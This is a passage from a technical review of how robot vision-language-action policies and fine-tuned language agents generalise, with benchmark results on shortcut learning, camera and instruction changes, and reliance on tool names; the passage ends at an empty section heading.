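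One explanation is that VLMs see few simulated scenes in pretraining and have to adapt to the graphics. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-VL-4B. They first trained the VLM to predict a real arm's movements from real images, then trained the policy with the vision encoder frozen. The first stage raised success in SimplerEnv from 27.6% to 45.7%. When it trained only the language part, success barely changed (28.0%). When they also trained the encoder during policy training, the first stage helped much less, raising success from 56.3% to 59.4%.

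Because the extra stage used only real images, Zhang and colleagues conclude that simulated graphics aren't the main problem. They think encoders trained to help a model answer in words don't capture some of the fine detail needed for control. For example, a caption can correctly describe a carrot as beside a plate without including the exact position and angle needed to grip it.

They use this to explain why pretraining is necessary but not sufficient. On their account, learning to describe images and learning to control a robot require similar changes to the network's features at first, but different ones later. A pretrained network has already learned the shared part, which is hard to teach with a few demonstrations. Further progress on language tasks doesn't bring the network closer to good control, so fine-tuning has to change the encoder.

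This account fits the results, but the divergence is a hypothesis, illustrated with a diagram and not measured. The extra stage also trained the encoder on images of the same robot and tables used in policy training. Separating the effect of movements from the effect of familiar images would require training another encoder to caption those images and comparing the two encoders.

### Random weights in five kinds of test

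Ye, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StarVLA-α*, ran a similar comparison on more benchmarks. They trained one VLA on all the benchmarks together, then changed only the VLM's starting weights. These are success rates in per cent, with the less visually varied version of a test where there are two:

| Starting weights | LIBERO | SimplerEnv, WidowX arm | SimplerEnv, Google robot | RoboTwin 2.0 (two arms) | RoboCasa-GR1 (humanoid) |
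|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 77.5 | 24.8 | 52.8 | 65.6 | 28.8 |
| Florence-2 | 93.2 | 53.4 | 65.7 | 77.8 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 95.5 | 65.6 | 77.1 | 87.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 97.8 | 70.2 | 79.3 | 88.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | 98.2 | 71.3 | 80.0 | 88.3 | 56.1 |

The policy that started from random weights learned to control a robot, succeeding in 77.5% of trials on LIBERO, where the test closely resembles the training data. Qwen3-VL's advantage was smallest there, at about 20 points, and largest with the WidowX arm, at about 45. Zhang and colleagues note that the WidowX test scenes look less like their training data than the Google robot's do. This pattern is consistent with pretraining helping most with unfamiliar images. But the WidowX test was also the hardest for the policy that started from random weights, and difficulty alone could widen the gap.

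Ye and colleagues found a clearer advantage for stronger VLMs than Zhang and colleagues did, but much of it comes from the gap between Florence-2 and the Qwen models. Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 perform almost equally well, and the newer Qwen3.5 does slightly worse on two of the five tests.

Starting from a pretrained model doesn't prevent large drops in performance under a shift. On LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera angle, lighting, wording and layout of the LIBERO tasks, the Qwen3-VL policy dropped from 97.8% to 79.7%. With only the camera changed, it scored 52.5%. Ye and colleagues didn't test the policy that started from random weights on this benchmark, so these results don't show how much worse the drop would have been without pretraining.

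Their tests on a real arm suggest that some shifts are much easier than others and that, as with RT-2, recognizing new objects is one of the easier ones. When the robot sorted waste, new objects lowered its success rate only from 87.5% to 85.0%. In another task, it had to place an egg in a particular cell of a carton, such as row 2, column 4. Success fell from 91.3% to 68.8% for combinations of row and column absent from the training data.

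### Pretraining on robot demonstrations

Besides web data, a policy can train on demonstrations of hundreds of robot tasks before fine-tuning on one. The Toyota Research Institute calls such a policy a large behaviour model, and its study *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) measures what the additional robot data contribute. The team trained its models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, of which 545 came from its own collection of 532 tasks and the rest from public datasets. It then compared fine-tuned models with policies of the same design trained on a single task.

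Both kinds of policy used a version of CLIP, an image-and-text model pretrained on web data. The single-task policies were trained from scratch only in the sense that they had no earlier robot training, so the comparison measures the value of broad robot data and can't show what web pretraining adds.

The trials were unusually careful. The operator didn't know which policy was controlling the robot, and the policies ran in random order. The operator matched the camera view to a reference image so that each policy started from the same scene. Each policy had 50 trials per task and condition on real robots and usually 200 in simulation. Other staff checked about a quarter of the real trials and disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.31% of those.

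For each task, the Toyota team tested whether the difference between policies was larger than chance would explain, with a 5% limit on false positives across all the comparisons. Real differences are easy to miss. If two policies each succeed about half the time, the difference between their measured success rates over 50 trials each has a standard error of 10 percentage points. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring noise.

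The table shows how often the pretrained policy had a significantly higher success rate than the single-task policy:

| Tasks | Ordinary conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In the pretraining data, simulated | 3 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
| In the pretraining data, real | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| New and simple, simulated | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New and complex, simulated | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| New and complex, real | 2 of 5 | no test |

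The shifted simulations changed lighting, textures, colours and camera positions, and sometimes added clutter. On real robots, the team used new objects or moved the task to a different robot station. In the first row, pretraining helped more under these shifts, and the overall gap in success rates also widened. The complex tasks seem to be an exception, but hardly any policy completed them under shifted conditions. By number of steps completed, the pretrained policy was significantly better on four of the five complex tasks, both with and without the shifts.

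Pretraining also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. When the task was to set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a single-task policy trained on all of them.

The statistics account for random variation between trials but not between training runs. Training again with a different random seed might have produced a better or worse policy, but repeating the runs would have been very expensive. The team also avoided shifts that would have made most trials fail, so the results apply to moderate changes. A coding error scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly, but a smaller rerun suggests that, if anything, this made the pretrained policies perform worse under shifted conditions.

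One failure looks like causal confusion. In a simulated task of turning a cup upside down, the pretrained policy succeeded in only 33.5% of ordinary trials, far below the single-task policy. In 89 of 200 trials, the arm never left its starting position, though it didn't get stuck this way under shifted conditions. Some of the team's demonstrations began with the robot standing still, and training on these pauses made policies slow to start moving, much like the stalled cars in CARLA. The team had removed the pauses from the fine-tuning data for simulated tasks but not from the pretraining data. Broad robot pretraining may therefore have taught the policy to stay still, although the team didn't establish the cause.

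### When more robot data hurt

Ye and colleagues found that robot pretraining can lower success after fine-tuning. They trained the vision-language model Qwen3-VL on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data, and then fine-tuned it for each benchmark. Compared with fine-tuning Qwen3-VL directly, the extra stage lowered success on RoboTwin from 50.3% to 30.2% when there were few task demonstrations, and on RoboCasa-GR1 from 53.8% to 27.8% even with the full set of demonstrations.

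A different collection, which included some of the same robots as RoboTwin, raised the RoboTwin score to 63.6% but still lowered the RoboCasa score to 35.4%. With the largest set of RoboTwin demonstrations, its benefit almost disappeared (88.6% with the collection and 88.2% without it).

The Toyota team found that training on part of the same public collection helped, at least when task demonstrations were scarce. But the team mixed those recordings with demonstrations from its own robots, and its policies didn't include a large VLM. Ye and colleagues trained a VLM on the public recordings alone, which may have damaged features it had learned from the web. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

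### Cleaning unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) combined both kinds of pretraining. Its model, built by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, controls a wheeled robot with arms. The robot cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in the training data, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes. The paper describes this as the first time a robot controlled by a single learned system had done such long and dexterous work in entirely new homes.

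The model starts from a vision-language model, trains on a broad mixture of data, and then specializes in household work. Only about 400 hours of the data show mobile robots working in homes. In the first training phase, 97.6% of the examples come from other sources, including other robots, laboratory tasks, web images with captions or questions, and examples in which the model must name the next step. In the final phase, the model also learns from people who talk a robot through a job one instruction at a time.

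The model uses this knowledge in two stages. Given a job such as "put away the dishes", it first writes a smaller step, such as "pick up the plate". It then uses that step, the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints to generate the movements. Web data can help the model decide which object to pick up or which drawer to open, while recordings from other robots can help with the movements.

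Black and colleagues credit the result to transfer from several sources: other robots, next-step prediction, spoken instructions and web data. Success in a new home therefore can't be credited to web pretraining alone. The shift is also milder than it sounds, since the 400 hours came from a variety of real homes and new kitchens have much in common with the ones in training. A new home tests whether the robot can cope with an unfamiliar layout, but not whether it follows the instruction or a visual cue that usually goes with it.

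Despite its broad robot pretraining data, π0.5 did not do better in every later comparison. On 11 real tasks with another robot arm, the ARX5, Ye and colleagues report an average success rate of 12.7% for π0.5 and 33.6% for their own model, which had no separate stage of robot pretraining. π0.5 was better at opening a drawer (50% against 20%) but never placed shoes on a rack, which the other model did half the time. The two models have different backbones and training methods, so the difference can't be attributed to the robot data.

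## Do fine-tuned robots follow the instruction or a visual cue?

When an instruction names one task and a visual cue points to another, many fine-tuned VLAs follow the cue. This is causal confusion rather than long-tail shift, because the demonstrations covered both tasks. How often it happens depends on both the demonstrations and the pretrained backbone.

### A crossed test with two viewpoints

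Suppose a robot learns from demonstrations in which camera 1 films the expert fetching the left bowl and camera 2 films the expert fetching the right bowl. Both bowls are on the table every time. The instruction and the camera angle each identify the correct bowl. Given the angle, the instruction doesn't help predict the expert's movements, so behavioural cloning doesn't favour a policy that uses the instruction.

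Familiar trials can't show which rule the policy has learned. Crossed trials can:

| Camera | Instruction | In the demonstrations? | Policy that follows the words | Policy that follows the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left bowl | Yes | Left | Left |
| 2 | Right bowl | Yes | Right | Right |
| 2 | Left bowl | No | Left | Right |
| 1 | Right bowl | No | Right | Left |

If the robot delivers the correct bowl in 8 of 80 crossed trials, goes for the wrong bowl in 60 and fumbles the other 12, its success rate is 10% and its shortcut rate is 75%. Fumbles count toward neither rate, so a policy can have a shortcut rate of zero and still fail nearly every trial.

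### Why pooled robot datasets encourage shortcuts

Pooling data from many laboratories can unintentionally link tasks to the settings in which they were recorded. Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot data, combines sub-datasets from teams that used different robots, rooms, cameras and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) took three policies trained on this collection and tested them in a simulator that recreates two of the sub-datasets. When told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset, all three policies picked up a Coke can, a task found only in the other.

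To measure how varied each sub-dataset is, they converted the first image of every episode into a list of numbers with pretrained vision models, and calculated

$$S = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert u-v\rVert^2}\right]}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the lists for two randomly chosen episodes, and $t$ determines how close two images must be to count as similar. If all episodes look identical, $S$ is 1. With $t = 20$, $S$ is about 7 if every pair has a squared distance of 0.1, and about 22,000 if the squared distance is 0.5. All the sub-datasets scored far below common image and image-text datasets. Even DROID, a newer sub-dataset designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower, although the exponential turns modest differences in distance into very large differences in $S$.

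The sub-datasets are also fragmented, meaning that their images form separate clusters with little overlap. Their instructions differ too, but less than their images do. Xing and colleagues suspect that this favours visual shortcuts, because networks tend to learn the features that vary most. In the earlier two-feature example, if the cue varies twice as widely as the cause, so that $x_2 = 2y$, training from zero ends with weights of 0.2 on the cause and 0.4 on the cue, and the cue supplies 80% of the prediction.

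They also calculate how closely task and viewpoint are linked when a dataset has two equal halves that share neither tasks nor viewpoints. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the halves, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint per half, $C$ is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints per half, $C$ is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still reveals which half an episode came from, though, so variety alone weakens the cue without removing it. The link disappears if both halves use the same viewpoints equally often.

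In controlled experiments on LIBERO, Xing and colleagues varied the range of viewpoints within each half and the distance between the two ranges. They tested a policy without language input, MiniVLA (a small VLA), and π0 (the predecessor of π0.5). With more variety within the halves, or less distance between them, all three went from relying completely on the shortcut to succeeding in some crossed trials. But more variety hurt performance when it came from giving each task its own viewpoint. This raised the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 and reduced MiniVLA's success in crossed trials to zero.

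For anyone collecting data, the most useful result is that demonstrations with another object can remove a visual shortcut. On a real robot arm, π0 fine-tuned on two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint, succeeded in 20% of trials that swapped the viewpoints. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75% and removed the shortcut, even though the new data still didn't show either original object from the other viewpoint. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success only to 55%.

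This implies that adding another laboratory's recordings to a pooled dataset may help little, or even do harm, if they share no tasks, objects or viewpoints with the rest. Xing and colleagues recommend keeping constant any factor that is hard to vary and varying the others independently of the task. Fragmentation might also help explain why training on Open X-Embodiment lowered success after fine-tuning in Ye and colleagues' experiments, but they didn't test for shortcuts.

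### The same demonstrations with different backbones

Whether a model takes a visual shortcut depends on more than the data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several VLAs on the same demonstrations of two LIBERO tasks, each with its own camera angle. They counted a shortcut when the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl. When the camera angles differed most, π0 took the shortcut in 99% of crossed trials, and π0.5 and MiniVLA took it in 100%. SmolVLA, which is much smaller than the two π models, never took it.

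SmolVLA was less robust than this suggests. It completed only 10% of crossed trials, against 62% of familiar ones, and in most crossed trials it successfully followed neither the instruction nor the cue. On a real robot, when cup colour and background had both been correlated with the task, it also followed those cues instead of the instruction in 27.5% of crossed trials.

Gerigk and colleagues isolated the backbone's effect by replacing SmolVLA's VLM and keeping the rest of the design. With an older version of the same VLM, the shortcut rate averaged 45%, though it varied widely between training runs. The variant most susceptible to the shortcut used PaliGemma, the backbone of π0. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average score on general VLM benchmarks, but the robot policy built on it had a low success rate and a high shortcut rate.

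So neither general ability nor size predicted resistance to the shortcut. With four backbones and one pair of tasks, the study is too small to establish what does predict it. SmolVLA normally keeps its VLM frozen during fine-tuning, which might explain some of the difference between it and the π models, but not the differences among its own variants.

### How the cue reaches the action

Gerigk and colleagues also looked inside the models. They recorded the internal state from which a policy computes its action, and averaged it over each of the two familiar combinations of task and view. They then compared the state $h$ in a crossed scene with the average for the same task, $c_{\text{task}}$, and the average for the same view, $c_{\text{cue}}$:

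$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}} \rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}} \rVert}$$

They call $m$ the action margin. It runs from −1, when the state matches the instructed task, to 1, when it matches the visual cue. If the two averages are 10 units apart and the crossed state is 9 units from the task average and 3 from the cue average, $m$ is 0.6 and the robot will probably go to the wrong bowl. Across 21 combinations of model and camera difference, a higher margin went with a higher shortcut rate (rank correlation 0.83). Computing the margin requires only the first images of the demonstrations, so engineers can check a policy without running the robot.

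Next, they blocked the action computation from reading either the images or the instruction, one layer at a time, and measured how the margin changed. In the early layers, the images pushed the action towards the cue in all three models tested this way. In SmolVLA's later layers, information from the instruction largely pulled the action back towards the right task. In the later layers of the models more prone to the shortcut, this correction was weak, or the instruction even pushed the action further towards the cue.

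### Task scrubbing

From this account, Gerigk and colleagues developed a remedy they call task scrubbing. Fine-tuning trains a small extra network to identify the task from the visual features alone, while changing those features to make the task harder to identify. The visual evidence about the task keeps shifting while the instruction stays the same, so the policy comes to rely more on the instruction. Task scrubbing doesn't erase the cue, since a new classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from the images.

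These are the results on LIBERO with the largest camera difference, in per cent, before and after scrubbing:

| Model | Crossed success | Shortcut rate | Familiar success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| SmolVLA, older VLM | 4 → 64 | 45 → 0 | 37 → 66 |
| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Scrubbing worked in two of the three training runs averaged for π0.5, but in the third the shortcut rate stayed at about 90%. In a second simulator, RoboTwin, where the background colour was the cue, scrubbing raised crossed success from 0% to 62% for π0 and from 0% to 39% for π0.5. It also reduced π0.5's familiar success from 97% to 57%.

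The real robot had to put a cup on the left or right target. With both cup colour and background as cues, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success on crossed trials from 47.5% to 92.5%. The version with the older VLM went from 0% to 100%, with almost no loss on familiar trials. Each figure comes from one training run and 40 crossed trials.

Scrubbing strength has to be tuned for each model and setting. Gerigk and colleagues chose it partly by looking at crossed success, which an engineer can't measure without knowing the cue. All their tests also involve only two tasks.

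Forcing the policy to attend less to the images raised the paper's measure of the instruction's influence above 90% in every model tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of crossed trials.

### What high LIBERO scores conceal

LIBERO has much the same flaw as the two-camera dataset. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations in almost the same layout, and the standard test repeats those tasks with tiny changes. Many policies now score above 95%. Two newer benchmarks change one thing at a time to help researchers interpret such scores.

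Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, vary seven factors in 10,030 test tasks. Three of the policies they tested show how uneven the effects are (success rates in per cent):

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
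| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Moving the camera can lower success even if the policy isn't relying on a shortcut, because the images are unfamiliar and some cameras stand twice as far away as in training. Changing the instruction is more informative. When Fei and colleagues left it blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well as before when the task was to pick up an object, and got clearly worse only on long tasks. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. For example, a policy told to fetch the butter picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in training. So rewording the instruction may have only a mild effect because the policy hardly uses the words, not because it understands paraphrases.

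More varied demonstrations help with the kinds of changes they include. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional episodes, which raised its overall score from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, which the new data included, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% under changes to the arm's starting pose, which it didn't.

Newer policies have raised the overall score on LIBERO-Plus, but they still score much lower when the camera changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, which is 2.1 points above π0.5, but 60.9% under camera changes. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scores 80.0% overall and 65.7% under camera changes.

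*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tests more directly whether policies respond to the task. Policies that scored above 90% on LIBERO still reached for a salad dressing bottle after the researchers removed it, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. The benchmark changes the objects' appearance or positions, the instruction's wording, the surroundings, or the task itself. Changing the task amounts to a crossed test, because it pairs one task's scene with another task's instruction.

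The newest full comparison comes from Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*. Averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the success rates are:

| Change | OpenVLA | π0.5 | RageVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look of objects | 93 | 96 | 72 |
| Wording | 97 | 96 | 93 |
| Surroundings | 68 | 53 | 86 |
| Object positions | 0 | 21 | 59 |
| Task | 0 | 1 | 52 |

RageVLA averages 72% success across all five changes, a larger version averages 73%, and π0.5 averages 53%. OpenVLA averages 52% even though it never succeeds when objects move or the task changes, so the overall score is a poor measure of whether a policy uses the instruction.

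The near-zero scores for changed tasks may be partly due to an error in the test. Singh and Kanjilal point out that the usual software takes the instruction from a file name that still describes the old task, so a policy that followed it would count as failing. In an independent rerun with the new instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 26% of trials. That is still low, and newer models have the same weakness. The policy in *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) scores 93% with reworded instructions, but 18% with moved objects and 21% with changed tasks.

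In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), 17 policies lose 25 to 42 percentage points on average when conditions change before the robot starts. The LIBERO-PRO team is now more cautious about the cause and says that examples such as grasping at a missing object don't by themselves establish memorization.

### A remembered place

A robot can also use the instruction and still ignore what is in front of it. To tell these cases apart, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, recorded where the gripper first closed. When they asked for a different object in a familiar scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place that belonged to the scene's original task. SmolVLA had resisted the camera cue, but evidently not the scene as a whole. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 had learned to link the requested object's name to a location, so they went to where the object had stood in the demonstrations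 for that object, whether or not it was there now.

Zhang and colleagues showed that π0.5 had kept the ability to find the object. When they moved an object, the model's attention from the object's name shifted to its new position, as it did in the original PaliGemma. However, the arm reached the moved object in only 29 of 200 trials. When they blocked the instruction's influence on the action through the image, the number fell to 0. When they instead blocked the instruction's direct influence on the action, it rose to 64. In the original scenes, blocking this direct influence barely reduced success, and the arm reached the object in 199 of 200 trials.

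So π0.5 located the object, and that information affected its movements, but it usually still went to the remembered place. Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one, without retraining, raised task success on one group of moved-object tests from 16.6% to 40.8%. In π0, neither block ever produced a reach to the moved object. Its attention had stopped following object names during training on robot data, before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO.

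### Is pretraining or the fine-tuning data to blame?

The results for π0.5 suggest that narrow demonstrations can overwhelm useful pretrained knowledge. *SCOPE* (2026) supports this with results from agents that don't clone such demonstrations. Instead, a general language model writes a program to control the robot. In one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks, these agents succeed in nearly every trial with moved objects. They get help from perception and planning tools, but their success shows that a general model can work out what to do when an object has moved.

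Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, used reinforcement learning to train a general 27-billion-parameter VLM on LIBERO tasks, without demonstrations or such tools. It completed 74.4% of the standard tasks, well below π0.5, but 57.4% of new tasks in familiar scenes. They compare the latter figure with 0.75% for π0.5, which comes from the original benchmark and is probably affected by the file-name problem. The advantage is still large against the 26% from the rerun. The absence of demonstrations may not be the only reason, because their model is also much bigger and reasons in words before each movement.

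RageVLA shows how much varied training data can help. Its action network has no pretraining and learned from 132,610 simulated episodes, almost all with rearranged objects. When objects move, it beats π0.5, which has more than 15 times as many parameters and far broader pretraining. But RageVLA also receives the position of every object from a detector trained on the simulator's labels, and its image and text encoders are pretrained. Singh and Kanjilal didn't fine-tune π0.5 on the rearranged data, which would have shown whether a pretrained VLA makes better use of variety.

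Fine-tuning on more tasks of the same kind isn't enough to make a robot succeed at new ones. In *InSpire* (2025), π0-FAST succeeded in 83.1% of trials on the 90 LIBERO tasks it was fine-tuned on, but in only 5.7% on other LIBERO tasks.

Policies with different backbones behaved differently after training on the same demonstrations, so the data can't be the only cause. The noiseless two-feature example, where the starting weights decided the outcome, predicts such a difference. Pretraining on web data evidently doesn't guarantee that a policy will prefer the instruction to a visual cue.

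It is still unknown whether the backbone's pretraining provides any preference between the instruction and the visual cue, because these studies don't run the crossed test on the same VLA with an untrained backbone. Gerigk and colleagues did test the effect of pretraining on robot data, by fine-tuning SmolVLA with and without its earlier robot training and using the same VLM in both. In RoboTwin, SmolVLA took the shortcut in every crossed trial without robot training and in none with it. Crossed success only rose from 0% to 5%, so robot training prevented the shortcut but hardly helped the robot complete the instructed task.

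## Do fine-tuned language agents learn what a tool does or what it is called?

Fine-tuned language agents usually learn something about both what a tool does and what it is called, but some depend so heavily on the name that they fail when it changes. This happens even when the prompt gives the new name and explains what the tool does. The drop in score ranges from almost nothing to nearly the whole score, depending on the model and the environment.

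### How an agent clones trajectories

A language agent acts by writing tool calls such as "click[xx-large]". A program carries out each call and returns the result as text. The agent's prompt lists each available tool's name, description and format. To collect demonstrations, engineers usually let a stronger model work through many tasks and often keep only the successful recordings. They then use behavioural cloning to train another model to predict each recorded action from the prompt and the full history before that action, rather than from a single observation.

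An agent's action is a string of words, so training rewards the model for reproducing the tool's exact name. If every recording uses "click", the model can get the name right by finding the tool with the right description in the prompt, or by memorizing that "click" comes next. Both rules fit the recordings. The second is a shortcut, and new tasks don't reveal it as long as the tools keep their names.

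### Renaming the tools

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the two rules with a test called PIPE. The test covers 16 environments from the AgentBench and AgentGym benchmark collections, including household chores described in text (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (SciWorld), online shopping (WebShop), database queries and word games.

PIPE puts a small program between the agent and the environment. The program changes the tool names in everything the agent reads, then translates the agent's calls back, so the tasks and the effects of each tool stay the same. One version replaces the names with synonyms, such as "navigate to" for "go to" and "grab" for "take", and the other uses meaningless symbols (z1, z2 and so on). Both versions keep the tool descriptions, and calling a tool by its old name produces an error.

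If $s_0$ is the ordinary score and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores with synonyms and symbols, the performance gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

The gap is the average score with the new names minus the score with the original names, so a negative gap means that renaming hurts performance. Before fine-tuning, the open model Qwen3-8B completed 46% of the ALFWorld tasks with the original names, 47% with synonyms and 52% with symbols, a gap of +3.5 points. After fine-tuning on AgentGym's trajectories, it completed 51% with the original names but only 36.5% and 37.5% with the new ones, a gap of −14. Fine-tuning therefore lowered the average score with new names by 12.5 points, a loss that doesn't show up in the ordinary score. With 200 tasks, the five-point gain on the original names could easily be chance, but the loss is harder to dismiss as chance.

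Other cases look quite different:

| Model and environment | Before: original | Before: synonyms | Before: symbols | After: original | After: synonyms | After: symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B, ALFWorld | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SciWorld | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, WebShop | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 |
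| Qwen3-8B, TextCraft | 70.0 | 60.0 | 63.0 | 72.0 | 61.0 | 74.0 |

In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's ordinary score by 26 points but its average score under new names by only 10, so about 40% of the gain remained after renaming. In WebShop, about 90% of the gain remained. Fine-tuning therefore often teaches the agent something useful as well as the names.

Fine-tuning may partly teach an agent rules that the prompt leaves out. In ALFWorld, an agent has to go to a container before opening it, and many kinds of mistake produce the same message, "Nothing happens". In *Agent-Environment Alignment via Automated Interface Generation*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) had language models write a wrapper that states such rules in advance and explains each error. The wrapper raised the share of tasks completed by a GPT-4.1 agent from 73.9% to 93.3% without further training. A fine-tuned agent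 can learn the same rules from demonstrations, and they should still work when "open" is renamed "unseal".

### The collapse in WebShop

The largest losses came from AgentLM, a family of older Llama 2 models that other researchers had fine-tuned on AgentBench trajectories. AgentBench's version of WebShop has only two actions, "search" and "click". AgentLM-14B scored 61.2 with those names, 4.4 with "query" and "select" instead, and 3.1 with symbols. The 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions fell just as far, so increasing model size did not help.

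Gu and colleagues didn't test the Llama 2 models before fine-tuning, so we don't know how much of this weakness they already had. They compared them instead with commercial models that had not trained on these trajectories, and one of these, GPT-5-mini, also had trouble. It scored 36.2 with the original names and 34.2 with synonyms, but only 1.3 with symbols.

In *One Task, Many Interfaces*, Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026) changed the names of WebShop's two actions to "find" and "press", and AgentLM-7B's reward dropped from 78.9 to 5.5. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B lost only six points with the same synonyms in AgentGym's version of the shop, so the choice of words doesn't explain why one agent collapsed and the other didn't. Better pretraining may have helped Qwen3, which is a much newer model, but the two agents also learned from different trajectories. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned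 Qwen3-8B on AgentLM's trajectories, but they tested it only on database and operating-system tasks, not in WebShop.

Puzzlingly, AgentLM-7B scored 75.7 when Tajdini and colleagues replaced the names with neutral identifiers, whereas Gu and colleagues' symbols had reduced its score to 2.4. Prompt details may matter a great deal, but neither study tests this.

### Calling tools that no longer exist

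Fine-tuned agents often keep using an action's old name after the environment has rejected it. In one WebShop task, the prompt listed "find" and "press" as the only valid actions. The agent wrote "click[delft]", received an error with instructions to use "press" instead, and then wrote "click[xx-large]". An ALFWorld agent likewise kept using "go to". The agents may partly be copying their own failed calls, which stay in the context.

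Gu and colleagues counted these calls. In SciWorld, Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.15 per task with synonyms before fine-tuning and 13.2 afterwards, while Qwen3-8B's average rose from 0.01 to 3.7. In ALFWorld, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B made fewer than one such call per task, but its score still fell by 14 points. Either a few tasks turned into long loops or renaming also disrupted the agent in less visible ways.

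### Measuring the preference for old names

A second measure, Interface Reliance, gives the agent a choice. The prompt offers every action under both its original name and a synonym, and both work. If the agent uses the original names $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$ and the synonyms $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ times, then over $K$ tasks

$$\text{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + \alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + \alpha}\right)$$

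The constant $\alpha$, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio of 3 means the agent uses the old names about three times as often as the new ones. Gu and colleagues run every task twice, once with each set of names listed first, and combine the results.

The logarithm keeps one long task from dominating the average. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls with old names and none with new names in one task, and a single call with a new name in another. The two ratios are 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, while the formula gives about 3.2.

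In SciWorld, fine-tuning raised this measure from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B. In ALFWorld, it raised the measure much less for Qwen3-8B, from 1.00 to 1.42. AgentLM had the highest value, 15.5, in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. That value is weak evidence about tools because the only names changed there were the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" at the start of each line.

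Interface Reliance can also fail to detect the problem. In WebShop, where AgentLM's score collapsed, Interface Reliance was 1.00 for the middle-sized model and 0.93 for the largest. An agent can have no preference when both names are available and still fail when the old one is removed. It may use whichever names come first in the prompt, in which case the results of the two runs cancel out. The performance gap is a better guide to what will happen when a tool is renamed.

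Longer training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on AgentLM's trajectories for eight passes and tested the model after each one. On database tasks, the scores with new names fell at first while the ordinary score rose, but they later recovered. The recovery was weaker on operating-system tasks, and the gap remained throughout a separate run on SciWorld. An engineer who uses the ordinary score to decide when to stop training could therefore pick one of the more brittle versions.

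### Where fine-tuned agents stayed robust

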